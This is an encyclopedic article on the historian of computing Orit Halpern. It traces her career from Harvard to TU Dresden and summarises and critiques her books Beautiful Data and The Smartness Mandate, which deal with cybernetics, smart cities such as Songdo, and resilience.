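# Orit Halpern: career and work of a historian of computing, from Harvard to TU Dresden

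## Harvard, The New School and Beautiful Data, 1994 to 2015

Orit Halpern is an American historian of science and media who studies how computing changed ideas of perception, reason and government. She holds the chair of Digital Cultures at the Technische Universität Dresden in Germany, and the university's *Chair holder* page describes her field as combining design with the histories of science, computing and cybernetics. Her first book covers designers, psychiatrists and city planners as much as mathematicians, because she wants to know how people came to trust data.

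Cybernetics is the postwar science of communication and control by feedback, which its founders applied to machines, organisms and societies. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named the field in the 1940s, had worked during the war on aiming anti-aircraft guns, where the feedback loop must also predict where the plane will be when the shell arrives.

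Halpern calls her histories of such ideas genealogies, a word she takes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. A genealogy shows how particular events and choices produced an idea that now seems obvious. Her other recurring term is epistemology, which here means a way of knowing that determines what counts as knowledge and how people obtain it.

### From public health to The New School

Halpern was a member of the Dartmouth College class of 1994, according to Dartmouth's *Orit Halpern*, and returned there as a speaker in spring 2025. Before graduate school at Harvard, she earned a master's degree from Columbia University's school of public health and worked in public health, international development and web production, according to NYU's *Orit Halpern*, a biography from one of her fellowships. She received her Harvard doctorate in the history of science in 2006.

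Halpern then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Duke University. NYU dates it to 2007-08, but Halpern's own book gives 2006–2007. The earlier year looks a little more likely because Halpern thanks Lenoir and Wald's group at Duke, and neither scholar was among the three convenors of "Recycle", the seminar attached to the fellowships that Duke's Franklin Humanities Institute (2007) advertised for 2007-08.

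Halpern was next an assistant professor of history at two divisions of The New School, a university in New York: the New School for Social Research and Eugene Lang College. Her biographies leave out the years, but dated sources indicate that she arrived in 2009 at the latest and left around 2015. In *Introduction*, a mailing-list message of 6 June 2009, Halpern (2009) described herself as a historian of science there. Parsons' *Meet our Affiliated Faculty* (2012) listed her as an assistant professor in April 2012, and her publisher gave her the same job title for a book that came out in January 2015. She had moved to Concordia University in Montreal by the time of Lohmeyer and Halpern's *Cinema/Cybernetics/Visuality* (2016), an interview about that book.

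While at the New School, Halpern was an affiliate of the design studies master's programme at Parsons, the university's design school. For autumn 2012 she announced a course called "Designing Security", on how designers in the Cold War moved from making objects to making processes. The readings included Foucault and the sociologist of finance Donald MacKenzie, and Halpern planned to run the class partly as a laboratory where students would try their own ways of collecting data. In her interview with Parsons, she complained that designers too often respond to problems other people have set, and said she wanted them to experiment and produce knowledge as scientists do. During the same period she held fellowships at New York University's Institute for Public Knowledge and at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin.

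### The dissertation and the early articles

Halpern's dissertation was titled "Screen-Memories: Temporality, Perception, and the Archive in Cybernetic Thought". Freud used the term "screen memory" for a recollection that hides another, and the title also evokes the computer screen. The dissertation is a genealogy of interactivity that connects the archive, where records are kept, with the interface, the surface through which a person acts on a machine and gets a response.

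Halpern summarised the argument in her 2009 message, when she was turning it into a book. She argued that Wiener and the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch, two of the first people to theorise how humans and machines might work together, borrowed and changed ideas from nineteenth- and early twentieth-century film, psychology, psychoanalysis, design and philosophy. Today's urge to store everything and have it respond at once therefore continues, in her view, older modernist worries about time, representation and memory, which would mean that the history of interactive computing starts well before computers existed.

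Halpern developed parts of this in several articles. *Anagram, Gestalt, Game in Maya Deren* examines Maya Deren's avant-garde films alongside Cold War psychology, game theory and cybernetics. The link is historical, since Deren was in contact with the anthropologist and cybernetician Gregory Bateson. Halpern found Deren's treatment of time both close to the scientists' and radically different from it. Another article compares Wiener with McCulloch, who both hoped that computing would act as a prosthesis for human limits. Halpern pointed out that this hope still relied on older medical ideas of a normal person. *Cybernetic Rationality* (Halpern, 2014), the last article before the book, appeared in the social theory journal *Distinktion* and shares its theme with the book's third chapter.

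The project changed before publication. The 2009 description does not mention "big data", but a few years later The Scholar & Feminist Online's *Orit Halpern* introduced the forthcoming book as a genealogy of "big data", visualization and interactivity. Halpern also told Lohmeyer that her first manuscript contained a lot of cinema and that the reviewers made her remove it, because they thought the media theorist Lev Manovich had already taught everyone to see digital media only through film. She did not quite accept this. She said that denying that people have repeatedly joined optics to computation makes digital media look newer than they are.

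### Songdo and the question of the book

Duke University Press published *Beautiful Data: A History of Vision and Reason since 1945* in January 2015. Halpern (2015) begins the book in Songdo, a city that developers started building in the 2000s on land reclaimed from the sea at Incheon, South Korea. They marketed it as a "smart" city, with sensors and network connections planned from the start.

Halpern asks what planners, companies and residents already had to believe for a city like Songdo to look like a sensible idea. Abe (2016) reproduces her list of questions in *Orit Halpern, Beautiful Data*, a review in the *International Journal of Communication*. She asks how space became "sentient and smart", and how knowledge, which once meant discovery, came to mean analysing data, perhaps in real time. She also asks why planners and companies now speak of sustainability and environment instead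 of structure, class and politics, and how people came to think of perception as "a capacity to consume bandwidth".

Suppose a road jams every morning. A planner who thinks in terms of class and politics asks why so many people live so far from their work. The operator of a smart city measures the flow, retimes the lights and sends drivers a quicker route. This may well shorten the jam, but people no longer ask the planner's question, though nobody decided to drop it. Halpern wants to explain how such questions disappear, and her four chapters can be read as a list of the beliefs the operator needs.

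### Communicative objectivity

Halpern calls this set of beliefs communicative objectivity, the postwar ideal of knowledge gained by managing and displaying flows of data. It departs from what the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison called "mechanical objectivity", a rule that spread among scientists in the nineteenth century that observers should let an instrument make the record and keep their own judgment out of it. Their best-known example is the physicist Arthur Worthington, who drew the splashes of falling drops as neat, symmetrical crowns until photographs in the 1890s showed him ragged ones. He then admitted that he had been drawing what he expected.

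Under communicative objectivity, more data arrive than anyone can look at, and the skill that counts is finding a pattern in them and acting on it. There is no single picture to protect from the observer, and seeing becomes an exchange between a person and a system. Abe quotes Halpern's description of the new observer as "both radically individuated and simultaneously networked", meaning that each viewer finds a pattern of their own and the system links all the viewers together. Worthington's fault was to put too much of himself into the drawing, whereas the postwar observer's is to be slow or to miss the pattern.

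Halpern's term best describes an additional standard that became influential in business, planning and the social sciences, rather than a complete replacement for the earlier one. Many scientists still try hard not to interfere with their data, and an ideal can be powerful in design schools and at IBM without governing a chemistry laboratory.

### Four chapters

Most of the dissertation's vocabulary survives in the first chapter, "Archiving". Halpern writes there mainly about Wiener and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and defines cybernetics as "a science of control or prediction of future action". Under that definition, a record is no longer kept as evidence of the past, as an archivist would keep it, but for prediction. A gun predictor, for example, keeps a plane's last positions only to calculate the next one. Tully (2015), in *Orit Halpern*, a review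 in *Science & Technology Studies*, argues that this leads to a new kind of truth, which depends on how dense a network is and how well it circulates information.

Tully was also pleased by how little this account of cybernetics has to do with the military. Halpern's reason, as she told Lohmeyer, was that computing's military origins do not mean that computers can only make wars, and that historians who write as if they did leave their readers less room to act. She learned from Foucault, whom she reads through Gilles Deleuze, to treat power as something that produces things, some of them excellent and some morally wrong. But military money paid for much of the early work at MIT, so readers who want to know why these ideas had such resources will also need other histories.

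"Visualizing" is the longest chapter, at 66 pages, and the one where Halpern fully introduces communicative objectivity. It follows three people who brought cybernetic ideas into design: the artist and teacher György Kepes, the urban planner Kevin Lynch and the designer Charles Eames. Lynch's best-known study, *The Image of the City* (1960), shows how this could work. He asked residents of Boston, Jersey City and Los Angeles to sketch maps of their cities from memory, and he treated the sketches as material for planning, so that people's perceptions became something a planner could collect. Halpern charges that in the work of such men the environment took the place of "discourses of structure, class, and race".

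The installation *Think* shows the mechanism best. Charles Eames and his wife and partner Ray made it for IBM's pavilion at the New York World's Fair of 1964-65. A steep bank of seats rose into an egg-shaped theatre, where the audience faced many screens of different shapes, all running at once. Nobody could watch them all. As Lohmeyer describes it, viewers had to extract patterns from a stream of numbers and images. IBM wanted to persuade them that a computer solves problems much as they do, only with more data.

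In Halpern's reading, the overload was the purpose of *Think*, because it made visitors process information themselves rather than hear about it in a lecture. She says that other scholars who write about these installations never ask what kind of watching went on in them. In her Parsons interview she also described how IBM used architecture, design and marketing to move from selling computers as objects to selling systems and networks. A quarter of an hour inside an "information machine" gave visitors some idea of what a system was. The installation is good evidence of what the Eameses and IBM wanted from an audience, but much weaker evidence of what visitors remembered. Diaries, letters or surveys from the fair would be more useful for that.

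In the third chapter, "Rationalizing", Halpern discusses the social and behavioural sciences and distinguishes reason from rationality. She told Lohmeyer that for Descartes or Newton, reason was the part of thought that nobody could calculate. A "computer" was a person of low standing who worked through the numbers and had no concepts of their own. After the war, the fast, logical calculator became the model of a rational being. McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts did much to bring this about. In a 1943 paper, they treated the nerve cell as a switch that fires when enough of its inputs are active, and showed that networks of such switches can carry out operations of formal logic.

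A machine like this needs neither insight nor sanity. In an essay on the Diaphanes site, Halpern quotes the discussion at a conference of leading Cold War scientists, who imagined agents that were "psychotic" but logical. This follows from the model, because a network can obey its own rules perfectly even when its activity no longer corresponds to the outside world. Halpern is interested in how the word "schizophrenia" helped these scientists picture new kinds of mind, and says she has no stake in defining it. Bateson went further and used the figure of the psychotic to argue that mind, body and surroundings form one system.

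Halpern turns to politics through Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who described governments as communication systems. A society understood this way can study its own data, and Halpern argues that doing so came to look like a duty. Social scientists moved toward "data-driven" research and began to value visualization as a test of truth and even as a democratic virtue. Abe singles out her point that researchers using the new methods looked to patterns in past data to predict the future and had little interest in the present.

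"Governing", the last chapter, centres on 1959. That summer the United States put on an exhibition in Moscow, where the Eameses showed scenes of American life on seven giant screens. Halpern says her discussion of the Moscow installations deals most directly with images that act on a whole population instead of a single spectator. The book also covers experiments on frogs' eyes. In the most famous of these, also published in 1959, McCulloch, Pitts and two colleagues recorded signals from a frog's optic nerve and found that the eye sorts visual data before sending it to the brain. Separate fibres respond to separate features, such as a moving edge or a small dark spot about the size of a fly. Together, the frog experiments and the seven screens illustrate the chapter's claim that whoever designs what people attend to also partly governs them.

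### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Tully called it "an ambitious and commendable history of the present" and recommended it as a successor to Emily Thompson's *The Soundscape of Modernity*, a history of how Americans learned to listen between 1900 and 1933. Abe praised Halpern for looking beyond the West, citing Songdo as an example. Halpern's publisher also quotes praise from *Isis*, *American Literature* and *Historical Studies in the Natural Sciences*, though publishers choose which lines to quote. Its quotation from the *British Journal for the History of Science* is less enthusiastic. Alexander von Lünen found the book "quite an interesting read" that shows how one idea can spread through all walks of life, "at least for a time".

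Abe's criticism is the most useful because it is specific. He found the book extremely dense and referred struggling readers to the abstract on Halpern's website. He also noticed that a paragraph on page 157 is repeated almost word for word on pages 158 to 159, and he asked why Halpern had chosen these particular figures.

Halpern has more or less accepted the first criticism. "I'm definitely an information overload kind of person," she told Lohmeyer, and she compared her way of giving readers a lot of material at once to the Eameses' teaching methods. She knows that this frustrates some readers. Her motive is partly political, since she wants to disrupt the tidy story in which computing progresses from bad central mainframes to open and democratic networks. This is a fair defence of the book's difficulty, but it doesn't excuse the repeated paragraph. It is also slightly awkward that Halpern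 questions communicative objectivity while putting her readers through the same exercise as the visitors to *Think*.

Abe's question about selection is more fundamental. New Books Network's *Orit Halpern, "Beautiful Data"* lists porpoises, pictures of Marilyn Monroe, frogs' eyes and the gardens of the sculptor Isamu Noguchi among the book's subjects. As far as Halpern explains her choices, she argues that Lynch and the Eameses worked in radically different ways but shared an epistemology. This is a decent argument, because an assumption shared by people who disagree about nearly everything in practice probably does not come from any one of their practices. But Lynch and the Eameses had all taken up cybernetics, so their work cannot show how far the assumption spread beyond such circles. A sample of ordinary planning offices or advertising agencies from the same years would be a better test.

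Her view of causes makes this harder to settle. She told Lohmeyer that she wants to get away from histories in which A leads to B, and that there are "many cybernetics", none of which anyone ever fully realised. Both positions are reasonable for a genealogist, but together they make the influence of cybernetics difficult to disprove, since almost any mid-century interest in process or pattern could count as another variety of it. There is enough evidence that a connected group of scientists and designers assembled a new ideal of knowledge between the 1940s and the 1960s, but less that this ideal produced Songdo. About forty years separate the World's Fair from the first buildings there. The personal computer, the internet and a great deal of property finance arrived in those years, but the four main chapters stay largely in the mid-century. Halpern returned to the smart city in her next book,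 written with Robert Mitchell.

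## Concordia University and The Smartness Mandate, 2015 to 2023

Halpern moved to Concordia University in Montreal around the end of 2015. Oxford University posted a recording of her talk *The Smart Mandate* (Halpern, 2015) on 16 November of that year, and the accompanying biography still listed her as an assistant professor at The New School. Conference biographies are often a few months old, so she may already have been in Montreal that autumn.

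Halpern became an associate professor in the Department of Sociology and Anthropology. Digital Earth, a fellowship programme, described her as a "Strategic Hire in Interactive Theory and Design". Universities tend to use that term for a post they create to build up a chosen field, rather than to replace someone who has left. In her case, the field included making things as well as writing about them.

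### Research-creation in Montreal

Canadian universities use the term research-creation for academic research done partly by making art or design. Its results can include installations or architectural models as well as articles. Concordia's centre for this work was the Milieux Institute, which had 442 members in eight "clusters", according to its *Annual Report 2019-2020*. Halpern directed or co-directed (her biographies differ) the Speculative Life cluster, which combined the life sciences with architecture, design and computing. Its BioLab ran a workshop on painting portraits in Petri dishes with pigment-producing bacteria. In November 2019 the cluster took students and staff to a former petrol station designed by the architect Mies van der Rohe, now a community centre, where they spent four days imagining ecological futures.

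Halpern's interest in mining lasted longer. For a summer school in 2017, she and three colleagues planned four or five days at sites such as Quebec's open-pit gold mines, then visits in Montreal to places marked by colonial history and the remains of the 1967 world's fair. Students were to read the novelist Octavia Butler as well as background texts in geology, according to Calenda's announcement, *Planetary Futures* (2017).

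A three-year project called "Reclaiming the Planet" then examined what to do with contaminated mines in the Abitibi region and how AI and big data were changing the mining industry. Governing Through Design's *Reclaiming the planet field notes compte rendu dun voyage en abitibi temiscamingue* names the partners as Halpern's cluster, a mining and environment laboratory under Mostafa Benzaazoua at the regional university, and the architect Alessandra Ponte at the Université de Montréal. Ponte's architecture students studied subjects ranging from beekeeping to the digital side of forestry. The partners hoped to find new uses for mine waste and better ways to measure environmental damage. They planned to present a publication, filmed discussions, data visualizations and architectural models in 2021, according to Ars Electronica's *Bois eau métal*. These design proposals don't show whether any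 mine operator changed its practice.

Halpern also directed D4, the Disrupting Design Research Group. *Orit Halpern*, from the Montreal festival MUTEK, describes D4 and Speculative Life together as laboratories that bridge the arts, environmental sciences, media and social sciences. All the projects above carry Speculative Life's name, so it is hard to say what D4 did separately.

### From a talk to a book

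Halpern wrote her second book with Robert Mitchell, a professor of English at Duke University, where she had once been a postdoctoral fellow. Duke University's *Robert Edward Mitchell* records that he directed its centre for science and cultural theory from 2011 to 2023. HKW's *Robert Mitchell* lists among his earlier books one on art made with living material and one on ideas of life in Romantic science. In 2021 he published *Infectious Liberty*, on Romantic literature, liberalism and biopolitics, Foucault's term for government that manages the births, illnesses and deaths of a whole population, for example through compulsory inoculation. Nobody has published an account of who wrote what, but the book with Halpern includes a long history of the idea of population, beginning with Thomas Malthus in 1798, which seems closer to Mitchell's field, while the material on computing and cities seems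 closer to Halpern's.

Halpern and Mitchell first set out the argument in 2017 in the journal *Grey Room*, with the media historian Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan. In March 2018 the Berliner Festspiele listed the book as work in progress, along with two comic books about machine learning and viruses that Halpern was making with her brother. MIT Press published the book around the end of 2022. Duke University gives the date as 10 January 2023, while one library catalogue dates the e-book to 2022. Halpern had left for Dresden before it came out. The book won the 2023 Michelle Kendrick Memorial Book Prize from the Society for Literature, Science, and the Arts, a prize Mitchell had already won in 2014, according to Duke University.

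### IBM's smarter planet

On 6 November 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis, IBM's chair Sam Palmisano gave a speech called "A Smarter Planet" at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. He spoke less about the crash than about a world of sensors and networks that would collect enough data to run supply chains, support democracy and growth, and protect the environment. Halpern, Mitchell and Geoghegan begin their *Grey Room* article "The Smartness Mandate" with this speech, though they concede that little in it was new. They think it matters because Palmisano made explicit a political promise that computing would take over much of the work of planning, and that humanity would survive its crises as a result.

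They call this promise the smartness mandate. A mandate can be an order, and Palmisano implied that every process must become smart or disaster would follow. It can also be authority granted by many people, as voters do, and a smart system depends on data from very large numbers of people.

*The Smartness Mandate* (Halpern and Mitchell, 2023) defines smartness as an epistemology, not primarily a technology. Their later essay, *Rethinking Smartness*, argues that the opposite of smartness is omniscience, not stupidity. An omniscient planner could allow for everything in advance. Since no such planner exists, advocates of smartness want a system that keeps measuring and adjusting, and they count its latest adjustment as knowledge. Someone could accept this view without owning any sensors, and a building full of sensors that always ran the same programme would not be smart in this sense.

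The article extends the history of reason in *Beautiful Data*, where the calculator became the model of a rational being. Halpern and two colleagues argue that the calculator has since lost that place too. Cold War strategists wanted fixed rules because they feared what a commander might improvise with nuclear weapons. The advocates of smartness welcome improvisation, expect constant turmoil, and see danger in an environment too complex to model rather than in one rival power. This contrast is a little too neat, because feedback was also a Cold War idea. Halpern and her colleagues admit in a footnote that cybernetics had its own ways of thinking about time and control, and they use her earlier work as their example.

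### Songdo in four parts

The article divides smartness into four parts: it happens in zones, works through populations, operates by optimization and aims at resilience. Songdo, the South Korean city that opens *Beautiful Data*, can illustrate all four.

A zone is a territory partly exempt from ordinary national law, such as a free-trade area. Songdo belongs to the Incheon Free Economic Zone. Its developers hoped that apartments would monitor residents' health through tests at home, but South Korean law restricted the transfer of health information outside hospitals. The zone's authority, the American network company Cisco and the Korean steel and construction group Posco therefore promoted lobbying to change the law. The zone is also a place for experiments. Engineers on the site openly called Songdo a "test" and admitted that the system did not work, but said they could fix the problems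 in the next city. Halpern and her colleagues find this troubling because no one ever has to judge a city that is always a demo.

"Population" comes from biology, where it means a collection of slightly different individuals whose mix changes over generations as the more successful differences recur. In Songdo, the individuals can be pieces of data, such as the traces left by a resident's phone, transport card and credit card. An operator can group journeys into one population to plan transport and electricity readings into another to manage energy. Each trace contains little information, and the smartness is supposed to come from combining them. *The Smartness Mandate* treats this as a new form of biopolitics. Companies now collect more of the data than states do, the data concern attention and shopping more often than disease, and phones send their location whether or not their owners think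 about it.

Optimization means finding the largest or smallest value of something within given limits, such as the least energy that will keep a block of flats warm. The article stresses that engineers usually settle for an answer that is good enough. Its example is a salesperson who has to visit fifty cities by the shortest route. With the starting point fixed, there are 49! possible orders, about 6.1 × 10⁶². A trillion computers, each checking a trillion routes per second for 15 billion years, would check roughly 5 × 10⁴¹ of them, about one in every 10²¹. Engineers therefore use shortcuts, including a family of methods that imitates evolution. The program creates many candidate routes, mixes parts of them, discards the worst and repeats. Engineers test a method on artificial problems whose best answer they already know.

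The arithmetic is right, but it only rules out checking every route. In 1954 three mathematicians at the RAND Corporation found a tour of 49 American cities and proved it was the shortest by excluding huge numbers of routes without examining each one. Good-enough answers are still normal in a city where traffic changes every minute, but the harder problem there is deciding what to minimise. A route that saves drivers time may send lorries past a school, and no algorithm can determine whether that is an improvement until someone decides how much weight to give the effect on the school.

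Resilience is a system's capacity to keep working by absorbing shocks and adapting to them. The ecologist C. S. Holling gave the word this meaning in 1973, when he distinguished it from stability, the tendency to return to equilibrium after a disturbance. Holling worried that holding a fishery at its maximum steady catch could change the ecosystem so much that it would collapse after a rare event it would once have absorbed, even though the fishery might look very stable. He advised managers to keep their options open, preserve variety and assume they do not know what is coming.

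Smart cities such as Songdo are planned for resilience, meaning a capacity to adjust, rather than for a final layout. Halpern and Mitchell contrast them with Le Corbusier's "Radiant City" and Ebenezer Howard's garden cities, whose designers believed that one particular layout would make life better. Halpern and her co-authors object that planning for resilience puts very different events into one category called "crisis". A mortgage crash and an earthquake have different causes, and different people could have prevented the harm, but the recommended response to both is more computing. Halpern and her co-authors also warn that a system can survive even when some of the people in it die.

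Halpern does not reject the idea of resilience. She had written about it separately in *Hopeful Resilience* (Halpern, 2017), an essay for e-flux's architecture platform, and the *Grey Room* article ends by finding value in Holling's insistence on uncertainty. Holling meant it as a criticism of the fishing and timber industries. According to the article, planners then used his warning against overconfident management to justify managing everything.

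The test-bed part of the theory fits Songdo very well, since it rests on what engineers said. The theory fits less well where it says that intelligence is spread among populations and no planner is in charge. Songdo is about as planned as cities get, since Cisco, Posco and a public authority dominated it and its land had to be reclaimed from the sea. Halpern and her colleagues partly answer this by calling smartness "both a reality and an imaginary" and noting that its infrastructure needs state support. But this makes it hard to tell whether a given sentence describes how a smart city runs or how its promoters talk.

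### What the book added

The book keeps most of this scheme and adds a much longer history, whose main subjects include the economist Friedrich Hayek, the biologist Ernst Mayr and the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*. It also emphasizes finance more. A review in the art and science journal *Leonardo* calls the operation in the book "derivation", after the financial contracts known as derivatives.

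The key case is the 1973 Black-Scholes model for pricing options. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price. Suppose a share costs 100 dollars today and the option allows its holder to buy at 100. If the share will be worth either 90 or 110 next month, the option will pay nothing or 10 dollars, and its fair price, ignoring interest, is 5 dollars. If the share will be worth either 50 or 150, the option will pay nothing or 50 dollars, and its fair price is 25. Wider swings make the option worth more because its holder can choose not to buy if the share price falls.

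Leonardo quotes Halpern and Mitchell's conclusion that the model prices an option by expected volatility instead of by the company's "underlying objective reality". This is slightly overstated, since the formula also includes the current share price. But the conclusion explains why they describe what smart systems do as derivation rather than optimization. The goal of optimization is to reduce disturbance, whereas someone who holds an option can profit from it. Smart-city developers can similarly profit from a failure in one city by selling the expertise they gained to the next.

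In *It's Not What You Think*, his review for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Selinger (2023) describes how *The Smartness Mandate* opens with the first image of a black hole. Astronomers made the image by linking radio observatories around the world, including in Chile, none of which could have made it alone. The book then turns to Chile's Atacama Desert, where Halpern did fieldwork and where companies extract lithium, a metal that the astronomers' equipment needs. The extraction uses a great deal of water in a very dry place, which leaves residents with less. Engineers there treat the shortage as a reason to develop more efficient methods, and Selinger takes the engineers' response as the book's example of derivation and resilience.

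### The reviews

All three reviewers thought the book important but had reservations about its conclusions. The reviewer for Leonardo called it "an excellent book" that goes beyond the usual complaints about technology companies running cities, but found that the authors don't always make their positions clear and that some passages, such as those on planetary sensing, imply an argument without fully stating it.

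Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, was the most exasperated. He called the book "vertigo-inducing" and self-indulgent, and still wasn't sure after three readings what its authors wanted. He mainly complained that they concentrated so hard on ideas that they gave few good examples. He made an exception for Hudson Yards, which shows in a few lines what is wrong with selling resilience as a product. The builders of this luxury development in New York promised protection from floods and terrorist attacks to those who could afford to live there.

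His own summary is the best evidence for the complaint. He writes that each observatory in the black-hole project is a "population", but in the *Grey Room* article a population is the whole collection, and an observatory would be one member of it. If a professional philosopher can still get the central term slightly wrong after three readings, the book has not explained it well enough. The article is clearer, partly because it keeps returning to Songdo, and is the better place to start.

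Davin Heckman, of Winona State University, liked the breadth that made Selinger dizzy. In *Orit Halpern and Robert Mitchell, The Smartness Mandate* (2023), he wrote that he could think of no other book with such thorough insight into this way of knowing. He particularly enjoyed the book's pun on *demos*, the Greek word for the people, who in a smart city become the subjects of endless "demos". But he found everyday life missing from the book. He mentioned refugees who must carry phones so that immigration authorities can monitor them, and homeless people who cannot pay in shops that refuse cash, while the same technologies are conveniences for a professional with a bank account.

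This criticism is fair and more serious than it first appears. *The Smartness Mandate* draws mostly on scientists, engineers, economists and companies, so its evidence shows much more about what the designers of smart systems intended than about whether the systems do what they hoped. Interviews with Songdo residents would help settle whether they adapt to the system, ignore it or switch it off.

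The article's breadth is another problem. It applies its four terms to Netflix, fitness trackers, share trading, flood protection and a whole city, and a theory that fits so many cases may not explain much about any of them. The terms do exclude an ordinary thermostat, which optimizes but has no population and only returns a room to a set temperature, so in Holling's terms it is stable but not resilient. A thermostat that learns from a million other homes is much closer to smartness. Unfortunately, the article doesn't work through a case that fails, which would show readers where the concept stops.

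Heckman also disagrees with Halpern and Mitchell about Naomi Klein, whose book *The Shock Doctrine* (2007) argues that governments use crises to push through free-market policies. Halpern and Mitchell think smartness is something newer, and that Klein too readily sees it as neoliberalism in disguise. Neoliberalism treats markets as the best way to coordinate scattered knowledge and the state as the guarantor of those markets. Heckman replies that Covid-19 seems to have proved Klein right, since institutions from the World Bank to universities used the emergency to promote unrelated digital plans. His evidence shows opportunism, but not that markets and smart systems rest on the same ideas, which is where Halpern and Mitchell differ from Klein.

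### What Halpern and Mitchell want instead

*Rethinking Smartness* is the closest thing to a reply to Selinger's review, although it came out earlier, in February 2023, on the blog of a Berlin research centre where Mitchell was a visiting scholar. Halpern and Mitchell object to the appeal to fear, but they do not want to abolish smart systems. They find the basic idea, that experts don't know everything and everyone is invited to contribute, hard to object to. They suggest bringing back the old-fashioned notion of progress, so that people could see the future as a promise and not only as the next disaster.

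Their models for this include the ecologist Suzanne Simard's work on forests as intelligent networks, and Winona LaDuke and Deborah Cowen's idea of "alimentary infrastructure", which would organise energy around Indigenous care for the land instead of markets. LaDuke and Cowen's proposal is the more useful of the two, since it at least changes who is in charge. Simard's work is a riskier choice. Halpern and Mitchell say that the principles of smartness "enabled" it, but her best-known experiment, on carbon passing between trees, dates from 1997, more than a decade before Palmisano's speech. Their claim holds only if smartness includes much older thinking about networks. In the same month as the essay, three ecologists led by Justine Karst also argued that popular claims about such forest networks had gone well beyond the field evidence.

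The book's last chapter makes a more definite proposal, to measure things by "nonprice metrics". Heckman doubts that this would make power more open. Governments have used rewards and punishments other than price before, and he mentions Stalin's use of food and the prospect of "social credit" scores for obedience. His objection also holds for less extreme cases. A city could rank its bus routes by how many isolated old people they serve instead of by revenue. Many residents would prefer that, but someone would still have to choose the measure. Halpern and Mitchell do not say who would choose it or how a resident could challenge the choice.

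The same gap weakens the essay's claim that smartness includes everyone. In the 2017 article, a phone adds its owner's movements to data about a population without the owner's knowledge. By 2023 the authors describe smartness as an appeal to include "previously marginalized voices". A commuter whose phone reports a delay contributes data, but nobody has asked the commuter whether the city should build a road or a railway.

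## The chair of Digital Cultures at TU Dresden, 2021 to 2026

Halpern moved from Montreal to Dresden in late 2021 or early 2022. TU Dresden has given both years for the start of her chair. Its *University-Wide Inaugural Lecture* (2022) gives 2021, while *Prof. Orit Halpern* (2022), a second notice of the same event, gives 2022. She gave an online lecture for the Warburg Institute in London on 1 December 2021, and *The Planetary Experiment* (Moss, 2021) announced her as an associate professor at Concordia. She may have accepted the Dresden post in 2021 and started in 2022.

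The chair belongs to the Faculty of Linguistics, Literature and Cultural Studies. The university's notices call it a "key" chair or professorship, while the university alliance EUTOPIA, in *Orit Halpern*, calls her a "Lighthouse Professor". Halpern is a full professor, and neither term is a separate rank. Germans often call a flagship project a "lighthouse", so the title probably marks a post meant to raise the university's profile. TU Dresden retained its status as a University of Excellence in 2019, and its proposal included measures to recruit researchers worldwide, according to *Measures and projects*. In *Structure and core research areas*, the university includes Halpern's appointment in its strategy for research on social change.

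She gave her inaugural lecture on 13 October 2022, in a monthly series that introduces new professors to the public. The lecture took its title from *The Smartness Mandate*, which was about to come out. Her research in Dresden has two main parts: a history of automation, intelligence and freedom, and a history of experiments on a planetary scale. Her clearest teaching role is in doctoral training at the Schaufler Lab. In November 2026 TU Dresden still listed her as chair holder in *Sprecherin* ("spokeswoman"), a profile on the site of a research centre for which she was spokeswoman.

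### Advisory posts

The notice of the inaugural lecture also mentions advisory work, including membership of a "Frontier Risk Working Group" at the World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings. The Forum's *Contributors and acknowledgements* gives the group a slightly different name, listing Halpern, then still at Concordia, as a member of its Global Future Council on Frontier Risks. The Forum uses "frontier risks" for unlikely events with very large effects. Its *The World Needs to Wake Up to Long-Term Risks* (2021) gives accidental wars and geomagnetic disruption as examples. Hayes reported for Carnegie Mellon University that the Forum had 40 councils of 20 to 30 experts each in 2020-21, so Halpern held one of roughly a thousand seats.

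TU Dresden also describes her as an adviser to the United Nations Department of Political Affairs, in a working group on AI in security and humanitarian aid. The UN merged that department into a larger one in January 2019, so if the university has the name right, the role probably dates from her Montreal years. The university's own statement is weaker evidence for the role than a list from the UN would be.

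### TUDiSC and the Schaufler Lab

Halpern was a spokesperson for the Disruption and Societal Change Center, or TUDiSC, which ran for six years and closed in 2026. Its members wanted to know how social changes arise and when they become disruptive. TU Dresden's *TUDiSC Says Goodbye* describes seven projects. Four dealt mainly with digital technology:

- DiDis studied how disinformation affects trust in political institutions.
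- DESIGNATE studied "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. A familiar example is a website with a bright button for accepting all cookies and a refusal hidden two menus down.
- DIPCY studied how privacy changes when devices are networked.
- DiaDisk studied what digitalization does to established routines in science and education.

The others had less to do with computing. TPM brought literary scholars, geographers and urban planners together to work on visions of the future, and DOUbT examined the part that "outsiders" play when cities change. In Disrupt!Research, ecologists and cultural scholars tried to work together with as little hierarchy as possible.

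Halpern shared the job of spokesperson, and her title referred to the centre's "concept group". These roles don't make her the author of the seven projects' findings. The university counts more than 150 publications from the centre, but that total may include work the centre didn't produce. The university's list of Halpern's own publications "related to TUDiSC" includes an article from November 2020, when she was still in Montreal.

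It is also unclear what the projects jointly established about disruption. The university's farewell mostly describes how the disciplines learned to work together. Agreeing on common terms understandably took effort, since the projects used "disruption" for things as different as a misleading cookie button and an outsider in a changing neighbourhood.

A new research field, "Disruption and Resilience of Democracies", will take up related questions in 2027. The university's Excellence funding continues for seven years from 1 January 2027, according to Silicon Saxony's *DFG and WR ten locations of excellence will continue to receive funding*. TU Dresden announced the field without naming its leaders, so it is unclear whether Halpern will have a role. Her work on resilience would be useful there. A parliament that still meets after losing its powers has survived in one sense, and researchers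 who measure the resilience of democracies will have to decide whether that counts as resilience.

Halpern is co-speaker of the Schaufler Kolleg, the graduate school of the Schaufler Lab, with Moritz Ingwersen, a scholar of North American literature. TU Dresden and the Schaufler Foundation set up the lab in 2020 to bring artists together with young researchers from the humanities and social sciences. The lab also has a residency for artists, whose speaker is Kirsten Vincenz. The university's research portal describes Halpern's role less precisely, listing her as a spokesperson for the whole lab.

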